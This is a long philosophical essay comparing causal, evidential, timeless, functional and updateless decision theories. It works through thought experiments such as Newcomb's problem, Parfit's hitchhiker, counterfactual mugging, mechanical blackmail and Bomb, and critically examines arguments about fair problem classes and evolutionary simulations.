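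The smoking lesion is awkward for a different reason. The lesion is a fact about the agent, not an act or a decision, so on a strict reading the problem belongs to neither class. If we treat the lesion as a circumstance, like the weather, which seems natural, then the problem is action-determined and smoking is the better act. But smokers in this problem have the lesion more often than other people do, whereas umbrella carriers don't get worse weather because of some hidden trait of theirs. Treating the lesion as a circumstance requires already holding it fixed when imagining a different choice, which a plain evidentialist doesn't do.

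### Gloria

Yudkowsky imagines an agent called Gloria, who is as good as anyone could be at decision-determined problems. The argument that nobody can beat her goes roughly like this:

1. In a decision-determined problem, an agent's payoff depends on nothing about her except her decision.
2. Gloria knows what each possible decision pays.
3. She makes the decision that pays the most.
4. Therefore, no agent does better than Gloria.

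When the outcome depends on chance, "pays" means the average payoff. In Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, taking one box pays $990,000 and taking both pays $11,000. Gloria takes one box, so she gets $990,000. Everyone else gets either $990,000 or $11,000, depending on whether they take one box or both.

The conclusion follows almost entirely from Yudkowsky's setup. Gloria always gets the largest number on her list, and the definition of the class guarantees that everyone faces the same list, so no one can get a larger number than she does.

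Few real situations would be decision-determined in the strict sense, because actual predictors would presumably read some people better than others. Suppose a predictor reads most people well, but one two-boxer has such an honest face that the predictor always expects him to take one box. He gets $1,001,000 every time, more than Gloria gets. The definition rules this out as a test because his payoff depends on his face as well as his decision.

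Gloria is also not a decision theory. She is given the list in premise 2, whereas a decision theory has to explain how an agent should work it out from what she knows about her situation. TDT does as well as Gloria only if its calculation produces the right list. The calculation does so in Newcomb's problem, where even causalists agree about how much one-boxers and two-boxers receive. The argument about Gloria does not help in problems where nobody can say whether a predictor's forecast depends on the agent's computation or merely correlates with it.

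### A matching result for causal decision theory

Causal decision theorists can give the same argument about action-determined problems. In those problems, nothing about the agent affects her payoff except what she does, so each act has the same average payoff for everyone who performs it. A causal agent who knows these averages chooses the act with the highest one, so no agent does better on average.

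CDT is therefore unbeatable on action-determined problems, and a theory that matches Gloria is unbeatable on decision-determined problems. People who think only action-determined problems are fair will say that Newcomb's problem shows nothing about CDT, while those who accept all decision-determined problems will say that CDT fails there.

Yudkowsky replies that action-determined problems are a special kind of decision-determined problem. Acts follow from decisions, so if payoffs depend only on what the agent does, they depend only on what she decides. Gloria therefore does as well as the causal agent on every action-determined problem, and better on some other decision-determined problems. The causal agent never does better than Gloria on either kind.

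For someone choosing which agent to imitate, this has some force. It means a causal decision theorist can't say that one-boxers' success in Newcomb's problem comes with worse results in ordinary life. But it doesn't show that the wider class is the right test of rationality. One could make the class wider still by admitting every problem whose payoffs depend only on what the agent decides and how she reaches her decision. This class contains all the decision-determined problems, plus the one that rewards alphabetical choosers. An agent who could adopt whatever way of deciding had the highest payoff would never do worse than Gloria, and would sometimes do better. No one concludes that Gloria is irrational, so the fact that one class contains another can't by itself make CDT irrational either.

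A defender of TDT therefore needs a reason why payoffs may fairly depend on an agent's decisions but not on her decision procedure. Yudkowsky and Soares say that agents may not control which procedure they use, but do control what they decide. The causalist agrees that the agent controls what she decides now, but denies that she controls what the predictor foresaw last week. So he thinks payoffs that depend on the forecast are no more her doing than payoffs that depend on her procedure. Each side judges fairness by what it thinks an agent controls, which is what they disagreed about in the first place.

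Yudkowsky acknowledges that he has not shown CDT to be "irrational", but he has shown that causal agents do worse than Gloria on a class of problems he finds reasonable. He then adds a separate argument about reflective consistency, which an agent has if she foresees the decision problems she will face and still would not want a different decision procedure.

### Problems that are hard to classify

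Yudkowsky and Soares themselves describe a difficult case for the definition, a game that punishes anyone who takes the same action as a copy of Fiona, their name for an FDT agent. Suppose the players press either a red or a green button and can't randomise. Fiona always loses, because she and her copy carry out the same computation and press the same button. Followers of other theories might win.

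The rules don't refer to how anyone reasons. If the copy presses red, every player who presses green wins and every player who presses red loses, so the game appears to be action-determined. But Fiona can't win by pressing green, because if her decision function had returned "green", the copy would have pressed green too. She therefore faces a different list of payoffs from everyone else, and the argument about Gloria depends on all players facing the same list.

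Yudkowsky and Soares think this game is intuitively unfair to Fiona. They suggest comparing her result with that of Carl, a CDT agent, in a game where the copy is of Carl instead. However, they say they don't know how to find the matching game in general, or whether one always exists.

It might help to require that any copy or model in a problem represent whoever is playing. Newcomb's problem passes this test because the predictor models each player, but Fiona's game fails because it contains a copy of Fiona even when Carl plays. The rule would be hard to apply, though, because a machine in the background might happen to compute the same function as Fiona without being built as a copy of her, and someone would have to decide whether it counts as one.

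*Problematic Problems for TDT*, a 2012 LessWrong post, gives a version close to Newcomb's problem in which TDT's followers earn less than CDT's. The predictor announces that she has simulated a TDT agent facing this problem, and has put $1 million in the opaque box if the simulated agent took only that box. The transparent box contains $1,000 as usual. A TDT agent knows that the simulation runs her own computation, so she takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. The simulated agent made the same choice, so the opaque box is full for everyone. A follower of CDT can work this out, take both boxes, and leave with $1,001,000.

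In another problem from the post, the player may take only one of ten numbered boxes. The predictor has simulated a TDT agent to find which box it is least likely to take, and has put $1 million in that box, choosing the lowest number if there is a tie. The best a TDT agent can do is choose at random with equal probability. All ten boxes are then tied, so the million is in box 1, and the agent finds it 10% of the time, for an average of $100,000. Anyone else who follows this reasoning takes box 1 and gets the million.

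The predictor in these problems never checks which theory the player follows, and she fills the boxes in the same way for everyone. This counts against dismissing the problems as bribes for not following TDT. It also makes them harder to exclude than the problem with the alphabetical predictor, who has to examine how each player decides.

A defender of TDT can reply that one could design a similar problem against any theory. This is true of the ten-box problem, since causal agents would be unable to find the money if the predictor simulated them instead. But it isn't true of the simpler problem, where simulating a TDT agent leaves TDT's followers $1,000 behind. A simulated causal agent would take both boxes, so the opaque box would be empty for everyone, and followers of CDT would get the same $1,000 as other sensible players. Replacing one theory's name with another's therefore doesn't always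 produce a matching problem, a difficulty Yudkowsky and Soares mention about Fiona's game.

Writers on LessWrong have also discussed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has far more computing power than the predictor, so she can simulate the predictor and learn the forecast before choosing. If the forecast was "one box", she would get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes and $1,000,000 by taking one. If it was "two boxes", she would get $1,000 by taking both and nothing by taking one. So if she treats the forecast as settled, she takes both boxes in either case. The predictor can't simulate the agent but can follow this short argument, and so leaves the opaque box empty. An agent without the computing power to simulate the predictor takes one box and gets $1,000,000.

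The payoffs in this problem depend only on which boxes the agent will take, not on her theory. It therefore seems to be decision-determined, but the agent who calculates more ends up poorer. A defender of FDT will say that she should not treat the forecast as settled, and should take one box whatever her simulation shows, which is probably what Gloria would do. But the agent has already calculated the forecast, and she then has to reason about what it would have been if she had decided differently. That requires an account of how to reason from logically impossible suppositions, which FDT's defenders do not yet have. This difficulty is easy to miss in the argument about Gloria because Premise 2 assumes that she already knows the payoffs.

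Yudkowsky and Soares say that one theory may match or beat all its rivals in fair problems "if a satisfactory notion of 'fairness' can be formalized". Until someone formalizes it, defenders of FDT must decide case by case whether a problem in which it loses is fair. Yudkowsky and Soares's treatment of Fiona's game is reasonable, because they would apply the same standard to Carl. But a defender who called a problem unfair only because FDT loses in it would make the claim about fair problems true by definition.

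Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a critic who takes FDT's odd advice, such as leaving a visible $1,000 behind, as a warning. If FDT agents disagree so sharply with ordinary judgement about what is rational, the critic might expect them to lose in some fair problem that no one has thought of yet. The critic might add that FDT agents are mistaken about causality, because they act as though they could control abstract functions and past events. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that FDT agents are no more deluded than causal agents, since a deterministic causal agent imagines performing acts it was never going to perform. This reply addresses the charge of delusion, but it gives no independent reason to expect FDT agents to win in problems no one has examined.

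### Testing theories as one tests medicines

Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, proposes a more systematic way to compare theories. He thinks decision theorists should use thought experiments to test theories the way researchers test medicines. A medical researcher varies the treatment, keeps irrelevant differences between patients from affecting the result, and records how many patients recover. A decision theorist would likewise judge a theory by its results instead of deducing it from axioms.

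Greene points out that in Nozick's original description, the agent is extremely confident in the predictor but might be wrong, so her confidence doesn't determine how much money anyone actually gets. Philosophers who say that one-boxers end up richer are assuming that the predictor is as good as the agent believes. Greene makes this assumption explicit by describing everything the agent believes about her situation, imagining a situation in which those beliefs match the real chances, and then working out the average results.

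He sets three conditions for a proper test:

- The agent's beliefs are accurate.
- She has unlimited ability to calculate.
- The rewards do not essentially depend on which decision theory she uses.

Greene calls a problem that meets the last condition "theory-extensional". Newcomb's problem meets it because the predictor rewards anyone it expects to one-box, whatever theory they follow, but a problem in which a demon kills followers of CDT does not. Greene says that counting such a problem against CDT is like rejecting a flu treatment because someone poisoned all the patients who received it.

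His conditions don't settle the hard cases. In the LessWrong problems, the rewards depend on what a simulated TDT agent does, but not on which theory the actual player uses. When the player is herself a TDT agent, it is unclear whether the rewards "essentially" depend on her theory. An agent with unlimited ability to calculate may also be able to simulate her predictor.

Greene thinks it matters more what the experimenter varies. If we vary the act and hold fixed everything the act doesn't cause, two-boxing does better by $1,000, whether or not the player can see into the boxes. If we vary the theory the player uses and let the predictor respond to it, players whose theories recommend one-boxing do better in both versions. Greene thinks the disagreement about Newcomb's problem is really about which of these to vary. On his view, someone who cares only about causal effects can still be a one-boxer,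 if the effects she cares about are those of using a theory.

Varying the theory also favours smoking in the lesion problem, as long as the lesion is equally common whichever theory people use. Greene stipulates that it is, because the agent believes that neither her act nor her theory affects whether she has the lesion. He therefore uses causal beliefs to decide which differences between people the test should remove. An evidentialist who doubted that these were the right differences to remove would not accept the result as neutral evidence.

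The test must also begin when the agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory the agent adopts can affect it. Greene says that comparing wealth in such a case would test whatever produced the agent, rather than how well the agent decides. Defenders of FDT recommend taking one box even then, because the forecast still depends on the agent's decision function. So Greene's standard supports one-boxing in fewer cases than FDT does, even though it seems designed to favour theories like FDT.

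Greene does not claim to have found the winning theory. EDT fails when the boxes are transparent. The philosopher Edward McClennen's theory, on which people stick to plans they have made, doesn't help an agent who learns of the prediction only after it has been made. Greene argues that Meacham's cohesive decision theory gives the right answer about smoking only if one interprets it causally. On that interpretation, it recommends one-boxing in Newcomb's problem only if the agent, before she had any evidence, would have given a probability above about 0.001 to being located before the prediction. Greene finds it hard to see how anyone could determine that probability.

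He mentions FDT as a possible solution, since it doesn't depend on where the agent is in time, but leaves its success to be judged by tests of this kind. He suspects that no theory does best in every proper test. He says we should compare theories if the rational act is the one that the most successful theory recommends, but a causalist who thinks rationality concerns the effects of acts has no reason to accept that condition.

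### Comparisons on selected problems

Daniel Hintze tried to use the argument about wider classes to rank decision theories in his 2014 paper *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. He defines one decision procedure as dominating another if the first does well on every problem where the second does, and also on some where the second does badly. He argues that TDT dominates both CDT and EDT, and that UDT dominates TDT.

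Hintze scores a decision procedure by the expected utility of having it before one enters the problem. A causalist agrees that it is better to enter Newcomb's problem as a one-boxer, so she can accept that one-boxing procedures score higher there and still think she should take both boxes. How procedures rank also depends on which problems one includes. If the problem with the simulated TDT agent counts, then CDT's followers get $1,000 more than TDT's in at least one problem, so TDT doesn't dominate CDT.

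Altair (2023), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, claims that TDT "consistently wins" on these problems. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Altair had been a research fellow, first published the paper in 2013 (MIRI, 2013). Altair draws causal graphs of two problems, one in which he thinks EDT goes wrong and one in which he thinks CDT does, and works out what each theory recommends, without running any experiments.

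The example used against EDT is a version of the smoking lesion involving toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection that, in the example, makes people adore cats and sometimes causes serious symptoms. Let *B* be the disutility of the symptoms and *s* the much smaller pleasure of adoring cats. Altair shows that an evidential agent will adore cats only if *s*/*B* is greater than the difference between the probability of symptoms among people who adore cats and the probability among people who don't. A causal agent always adores cats, because doing so adds *s* and has no effect on the infection.

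Suppose that the symptoms have a utility of −1,000, cats have a utility of 10, and 30% of cat lovers have the symptoms, compared with 10% of other people. The evidentialist avoids cats, since 10 is less than 0.2 × 1,000 = 200. Altair counts this as a failure. But as with smoking, the abstainers do better on average, with −100 against 10 − 300 = −290 for the cat lovers. Altair must therefore be using some other standard of winning. He explains in a footnote that the correct result is the one that maximises expected utility, "which itself is judged in part by our intuition". If we judge winning partly by intuition, TDT's winning can't be independent support for that intuition.

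*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) has a similar difficulty. The paper extends both theories to agents who make several choices in a row, and reports that CDT does badly in variants of Newcomb's problem while EDT does badly in variants of the toxoplasmosis problem. It acknowledges that which theory is better depends on which decision one considers correct in each problem, then proposes that "whether you win" is what ultimately counts. But in the toxoplasmosis problem, we can't say who has won until we know which decision is correct.

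Altair uses the prisoner's dilemma to argue against CDT. Two players who can't communicate must each cooperate or defect. Suppose a player gets 4 for defecting while the other cooperates, 3 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating while the other defects. Whatever the other player does, a player gets 1 more by defecting, so a CDT agent defects. Two CDT agents therefore get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had cooperated. TDT agents who know that they reason alike cooperate and get 3 each.

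TDT's followers get more here, but partly because of whom they play. A causal agent who played against a cooperating TDT agent would get 4, and the TDT agent would get 1. Which theory earns more in a mixed population depends on how often followers of each theory meet and how well they recognise one another.

### An evolutionary contest

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulates populations of this kind. His agents play a game many times. Those that earn more are more likely to copy themselves, and those that earn less are more likely to die. In each generation, 1% of the agents reproduce, 1% die, and 0.1% change to a random type. Topper hopes that if FDT agents spread, they will show the advantage of being the kind of agent who cooperates or takes one box. The simulations compare FDT with CDT and some simpler types, but not with EDT.

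In his prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 7 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the cooperator gets 1. The population of 10,000 starts with equal numbers of FDT agents, agents who always cooperate, and agents who always defect, as causal agents would. Before each game, each player receives a signal about the other's type that is right 90% of the time. FDT agents work out that they should cooperate if the signal identifies the opponent as another FDT agent, and defect otherwise. In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8 per game, defectors 6.1, and unconditional cooperators 3.1. Over 750 generations, FDT agents come to dominate the population.

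FDT agents get their advantage from playing one another. When an FDT agent meets a defector, it averages 3.85 and the defector averages 4.3, because the FDT agent sometimes mistakes the defector for another FDT agent. When two FDT agents meet, they average 6.7 each, while two defectors get 4 each.

This is not a fair problem by Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, because an agent's payoff depends on its type as well as its behaviour. If a new type of agent behaved exactly as FDT agents do but sent its own signal, FDT agents would still usually defect against it. In Greene's terms, the other players reward an agent for the theory it uses. But any agents that recognised their own type, cooperated with it and defected against everyone else would earn what the FDT agents earn, however they arrived at that policy. Topper's result shows that such a policy can spread, and that FDT, unlike CDT, gives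 its followers a reason to adopt it.

FDT agents still succeed when Topper randomly varies the payoffs. They stop cooperating when he lowers the signal's accuracy to about 60%, and then spread at the same rate as defectors. An accuracy of around 65% is enough for them to take over eventually.

FDT agents also take over when causal agents start with about nine-tenths of the population, but only with mutation. Topper reports that FDT agents start cooperating with one another only when the two groups are about equal in size. Until then they defect like everyone else and have no advantage. Random mutation raises their numbers because it moves the population towards equal shares of each type, whatever each type earns. When Topper turns mutation off, the ratio stays at about nine to one.

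In another of his games, players guess a number from 0 to 100, trying to get as close as possible to two-thirds of the average guess. The population starts with equal numbers of random guessers, CDT agents and FDT agents. CDT agents guess 23.68. FDT agents assume that other FDT agents will guess as they do, and they guess 21.05, which is exactly two-thirds of the average. In the long run, FDT agents make up about 78% of the population and CDT agents about 22%.

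However, Topper programmed the CDT agents to ignore one another when they estimate the average. He admits that this treatment is shallow, and nothing in CDT requires it. A CDT agent who knows that a third of the players are CDT agents can predict their guesses without believing that she influences them. If the CDT agents make this prediction, they solve the same equation as the FDT agents, and all of them guess 20. The average is then (50 + 20 + 20) ÷ 3 = 30, and two-thirds of it is 20, so they tie. The scoring also magnifies small errors. A perfect guess earns 1,000, while the CDT agents' guess, which is 2.63 too high, earns about 0.38.

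The remaining game is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. One always contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time puts $10,000 in the other if it expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. FDT agents leave it, and average 0.99 × $10,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $9,910. CDT agents take everything they see, and average 0.01 × $11,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $1,100. FDT agents earn about nine times as much, so they quickly take over. When Topper picks the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy at random, FDT agents quickly dominate in three of six runs. By his formulas, they have no advantage if the predictor is too inaccurate or the two prizes are too similar, because FDT then also recommends taking both boxes.

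Topper says he would rather see the dispute over the visible $1,000 "settled empirically than by philosophical argument". But the simulation adds nothing to the two averages except a rule that higher earners reproduce faster. Causalists accept both averages and would have predicted that FDT agents would spread. They deny only that an agent who sees $11,000 in front of her should leave $1,000 of it behind. No agent in the simulation gets more than she would have got by taking both boxes in front of her.

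## Measuring before or after the agent learns her situation

Topper's averages cover everyone who enters the transparent-box game, while the causalist's objection is about one agent who has already seen that both boxes are full. Both sides can have the arithmetic right, because expected utility depends on the beliefs used to calculate it. The same policy can have the highest expected utility given an agent's beliefs before an observation and the lowest given her beliefs after it.

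The prior expected utility of a policy is its average payoff, weighted by the probabilities the agent starts with. The updated expected utility of an act is the average she calculates once she has taken her observation into account. Let P(*x*) be the starting probability that she observes *x*, and V(*a*, *x*) the value of doing *a* after observing *x*. A policy π, which prescribes the act π(*x*) after each *x*, has a prior expected utility of

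Σ P(*x*) × V(π(*x*), *x*),

added up over all the possible observations. In most problems, what she would do after one observation affects neither how likely that observation is nor what she would get after a different one. She can then make the whole sum as large as possible by choosing the best act after each observation, so the two measures agree.

An objection by the philosopher William MacAskill shows why it matters that the prior ranks policies. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019), he imagines that he once believed he preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but learned from tasting both that he prefers hummus. He argues that anyone who judges by the prior, which favours avocado, would order the wrong sandwich. Abram Demski, a defender of UDT, replies in the comments that the best policy by the prior is to order whichever sandwich one turns out to like.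 Suppose MacAskill was 60% confident that he would prefer avocado, and that the sandwich he prefers is worth 1 to him and the other 0. Before he tastes them, always ordering avocado has an expected value of 0.6, and ordering according to taste has an expected value of 1.

The measures separate when somebody predicts what the agent would do after an observation and acts on the prediction.

### Parfit's hitchhiker

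In a problem that Yudkowsky and Soares take from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying. Being left to die would be as bad for the traveller as losing $1,000,000.

If the driver is equally accurate about honest and dishonest travellers, a traveller who would pay has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while one who would refuse has an expected loss of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. But once the traveller is in the city, paying costs her $1,000 and refusing costs her nothing.

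| | Value before the driver decides | Value after reaching the city |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$10,990 | −$1,000 |
| Refuse | −$990,000 | $0 |

CDT and EDT both recommend refusing to pay once the traveller is in the city. A traveller who follows either theory and foresees this can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind. FDT recommends paying. An FDT agent asks what would happen if her decision function returned "refuse" for a traveller who has reached the city, and concludes that she would probably never have got there. She can conclude this because she doesn't hold her observations fixed when she compares acts.

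Of 1,000 travellers who would pay, about 990 reach the city, compared with about 10 of 1,000 who would refuse. Among those who arrive, each refuser is $1,000 better off than each payer. So each theory's supporters can point to a group in which its followers do better.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the problem has the same structure as Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. They suspect that people who would pay the driver but take both boxes are reacting to how the stories are told, since refusing to pay the driver means betraying someone who saved your life. That moral element also weakens the case as evidence for FDT, because a causal agent who minds breaking a promise more than losing $1,000 will also pay, so the driver will rescue her.

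Judging by what is best in advance has some intuitive appeal. Schwarz, in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, reports that few of the one-boxers in an undergraduate class he taught were evidentialists. After discussion, many of them accepted that their reasoning also supported one-boxing when both boxes are transparent, where EDT recommends taking both. They argued that a commitment to one-boxing would make the million likely to be there.

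### Counterfactual mugging

The traveller who pays is alive because she is the kind of person who pays, but the agent who pays in counterfactual mugging gets nothing in return and knows it. Vladimir Nesov posed this problem on LessWrong in 2009. An honest and perfectly reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, he gives her $10,000, but only if she would have paid him on tails. He tells her all this, shows her that the coin has landed tails, and asks for the money.

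Before the toss, being someone who pays is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and being someone who refuses is worth nothing. Once the agent knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is still worth nothing, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing. UDT recommends paying, because the agent follows the policy that was best by her prior. FDT also recommends paying, even in the version that chooses single acts, because the agent doesn't hold the result of the toss fixed and so counts the $10,000 that the output "pay" would have brought her on heads.

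A supporter of paying can say that agents who pay will be richer on average if many people face the predictor, or if one person faces him many times. But the agent in the story may face him only once, in which case she gives up $100 for a prize she knows she will never receive.

### How TDT compares with UDT

In counterfactual mugging, an agent who follows Yudkowsky's 2010 version of TDT first updates on the news that the coin landed tails. The coin doesn't depend on her computation, so she holds tails fixed whichever output she considers. Paying would then lose her $100 and gain her nothing, so she refuses.

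TDT's advice in Parfit's hitchhiker is less clear, because the driver's forecast makes the traveller's arrival in the city depend on her computation. If she recalculates everything that depends on the computation's output, including her presence in the city, she concludes that refusing would have left her in the desert, so she pays. If she treats what she has seen as fixed, she refuses. Mechanical blackmail, discussed below, raises the same question about a letter the agent has already received.

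| | Parfit's hitchhiker | Counterfactual mugging |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| EDT | Refuse | Refuse |
| TDT | Pay, if the agent recalculates her own arrival | Refuse |
| FDT and UDT | Pay | Pay |

In counterfactual mugging, UDT's expected utility before the coin toss is $4,950 higher than TDT's. If higher expected utility in advance shows that a theory is correct, this case counts against TDT, which Yudkowsky used such comparisons to support. If the problem includes the coin toss, it is also decision-determined, so Gloria, his ideal agent, would be someone who pays. Yudkowsky claims that an evidential or causal agent who could change her own decision procedure would choose to imitate a timeless agent on a large class of problems. But an agent making that choice before this toss would imitate an updateless agent instead.

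A defender of TDT could say that refusing is right, since the agent could have received the $10,000 only if the coin had landed heads, and she knows it landed tails. This is a reasonable position, and it preserves TDT's advantage in the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent learns nothing relevant between the forecast and her choice. But the defender can then no longer use prior expected utility as the test. She must also explain why a traveller who has already reached the city should consider that she could have been left in the desert, if an agent who has seen tails should ignore what would have happened on heads.

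### Mechanical blackmail

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has information that would cost both her and her victim $1,000,000 if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She can't stop the program once it is running, so she runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. The program then sends the victim a letter.

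A victim who has received the letter loses $1,000 if she pays and $1,000,000 if she refuses, so CDT and EDT both recommend paying. (In XOR blackmail, where paying prevents nothing, only EDT recommends paying.) FDT recommends refusing. If the blackmailer never makes mistakes, people who would refuse never receive the letter and lose nothing, while people who would pay always lose $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares also consider a blackmailer who sometimes mistakes a refuser for a payer. If the probability of this mistake is *e*, a policy of refusing has an expected loss of *e* × $1,000,000. They assume that anyone who would pay always receives the letter, so a policy of paying always costs $1,000. The two policies are equally good when *e* is 0.1%.

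| Probability of the mistake | Expected loss from refusing | Loss from paying | Better policy in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011% | $110 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.09% | $900 | $1,000 | Refuse |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 | Neither |
| 0.11% | $1,100 | $1,000 | Pay |

Yudkowsky and Soares correctly say that an FDT agent refuses when the error rate is 0.09%. They also say that she pays when it is 0.011%, but refusing at that rate costs only $110 in expectation, so she would still refuse. They probably meant 0.11%, at which she would pay.

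At an error rate of 0.09%, about 9 of every 10,000 refusers receive the letter. Each of the nine loses $1,000,000, so the 10,000 refusers lose $9 million in total, while 10,000 payers lose $10 million. FDT therefore saves its followers $100 each on average, but the nine who receive the letter could each have saved $999,000 by paying. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an FDT agent should refuse even after she receives the letter and knows that the blackmailer has misjudged her.

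In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), Schwarz calls this kind of advice "insane". In his version, the victim can avoid ruin by paying $1 to a very reliable blackmailer, and she is certain she will never face such a situation again. FDT tells her to refuse because people who refuse are seldom blackmailed. Schwarz replies that she is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be. He also objects to judging an act solely by what happens in situations where the agent never performs it, as FDT does when it favors refusing because the blackmailer would have left her alone.

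One commenter on Schwarz's post correctly replies that FDT recommends paying a fallible blackmailer if the demand is small enough. If ruin would cost $1,000,000 and the demand is $1, FDT recommends paying whenever the blackmailer misjudges more than one refuser in a million. But Schwarz's objection still applies to a blackmailer who makes fewer mistakes than that. Another defender suggests that the person reading the letter can't assume she is real, since she may be a hypothetical version of herself that the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

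He also questions how Yudkowsky and Soares measure success. Among people who are blackmailed, CDT's followers do far better than FDT's. FDT's followers do better only if we also count how seldom they are blackmailed. But a follower of CDT can also discourage blackmailers if she would rather ruin them than submit. She will refuse to pay, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave her alone. A comparison made before the agents learn their situation therefore depends on what they want as well as on which theory they follow.

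A commenter on Schwarz's post offers a more ordinary example. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday for walking her dog. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9. By FDT's calculation, Fred ends up with $11 if he returns the money and $10 if he keeps it, so he should return it. But Fred already has the $20, and Alice can't take any of it from him. Few people would think he has a reason to give her $9.

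### Bomb

MacAskill's main example is more extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and she will burn slowly to death if she takes it. The right box is empty and costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of her, and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulation chose the right box. The predictor makes a mistake only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The predictor left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right box. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

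Let *B* be the amount of money that would be as bad to lose as burning to death. Someone who would take the left box almost always finds it empty, so her expected loss in advance is *B*/10²⁴. Someone who would take the right box always loses $100.

| | Value in advance | Value after seeing the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take the left box | −*B*/10²⁴ | −*B* |
| Take the right box | −$100 | −$100 |

Taking the left box has higher expected utility before the agent learns her situation, unless *B* is more than $10²⁶. FDT therefore recommends taking it, even though she can see the bomb. CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100.

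MacAskill thinks this violates a principle he calls "Guaranteed Payoffs": an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks any plausible decision theory must respect it. The principle is hard to reject when someone is looking at a bomb. But if money is all that matters, it also implies that the traveller in the city should not pay the driver and that someone who has seen tails should keep her $100. Anyone who thinks those agents should pay because paying is the best policy has already rejected the principle, though Bomb makes that position harder to defend.

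Demski accepts FDT's recommendation. He compares the agent to a gambler who takes a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, loses, and complains that the bet was irrational. As the problem is described, someone who would take the left box will almost never see a bomb, so he thinks a policy should give that outcome almost no weight. This is a good defence of the policy. But the gambler has no choice left when he learns that he has lost, whereas the agent facing the boxes can still save her life for $100.

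Another commenter asks what the simulated agent sees. If she sees an empty left box, she takes it. The real agent then sees a bomb only if the predictor made a mistake, and UDT can recommend taking the left box when it is empty and the right box when the left contains a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) closes this loophole by stipulating that the predictor forecasts what the agent would do if she saw the bomb.

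If the simulation also sees a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. The commenter points out that a selfish agent would have reason to take the right box. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking the left box will kill her. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me". The commenter, who is otherwise sympathetic to UDT, concludes that the objection works if UDT is a theory for human beings, who are plausibly selfish in this way. When someone says that even a selfish person would bind herself in advance to taking the left box, the commenter answers that she did not in fact do so, and that it is now rational for her to take the right one.

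*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) defends FDT by appealing to subjunctive dependence between the agent and her predictor. But a critic can accept that the predictor ran the agent's decision procedure and still deny that this matters once she knows where the bomb is.

FDT's alarming advice in Bomb also depends on the agent starting with almost no doubt about the predictor. Suppose she began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that the predictor was a fraud who planted a bomb at random half the time. The policy of taking the left box then has an expected loss of about *B*/2,000,000, which is more than $100 if burning to death is worse than losing $200 million. With that small doubt in her prior, even an FDT agent may take the right box.

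### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation case, an agent is deciding whether to have a child and is sure that having one would make her miserable. But she would rather be miserable than never have existed, and she has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, there is a significant chance that she would never have been born. Schwarz concludes that FDT recommends having the child.

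Schwarz gives no numbers, and whether FDT recommends having a child depends on them. Suppose never existing is worth 0, a miserable life with a child is worth 60, and a happy life without one is worth 100. Let *q* be the probability that she would never have existed if FDT recommended not having children. By FDT's calculation, having a child is worth 60 and not having one is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so she should have a child if *q* is more than 40%. A CDT agent who has already been born doesn't have a child, and her life is worth 100. This is what Schwarz means when he says that FDT agents have "a much worse life" than CDT agents.

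One reply is that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different options. A causal agent who doesn't have a child gets a good life, but an FDT agent who made the same choice would never have existed. This argument is awkward for FDT's defenders because they reject the same complaint when two-boxers make it about Newcomb's problem.

Another commenter argues that the father can't have faced the same choice. The agent has a reason to procreate because her existence depends on what FDT recommended to him, but his existence didn't depend in the same way on his own choice. If his own father also faced the choice, the same problem arises for the grandfather. Schwarz answers that the agent only has to believe her father probably faced the same choice, and that CDT and EDT can handle such a belief. He says he would change his mind if someone properly applied FDT to the case and got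 a different answer. That may be difficult while FDT has no settled method for reasoning about different outputs.

Schwarz adds that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation. They might do better if we averaged over possible people and counted those never born as zeros, because more of their children would exist. But in this case the earlier standpoint would have to be from before the agent was conceived, when she had no beliefs or preferences. In counterfactual mugging, the agent already exists before the coin toss, and paying would serve the interests she has then.

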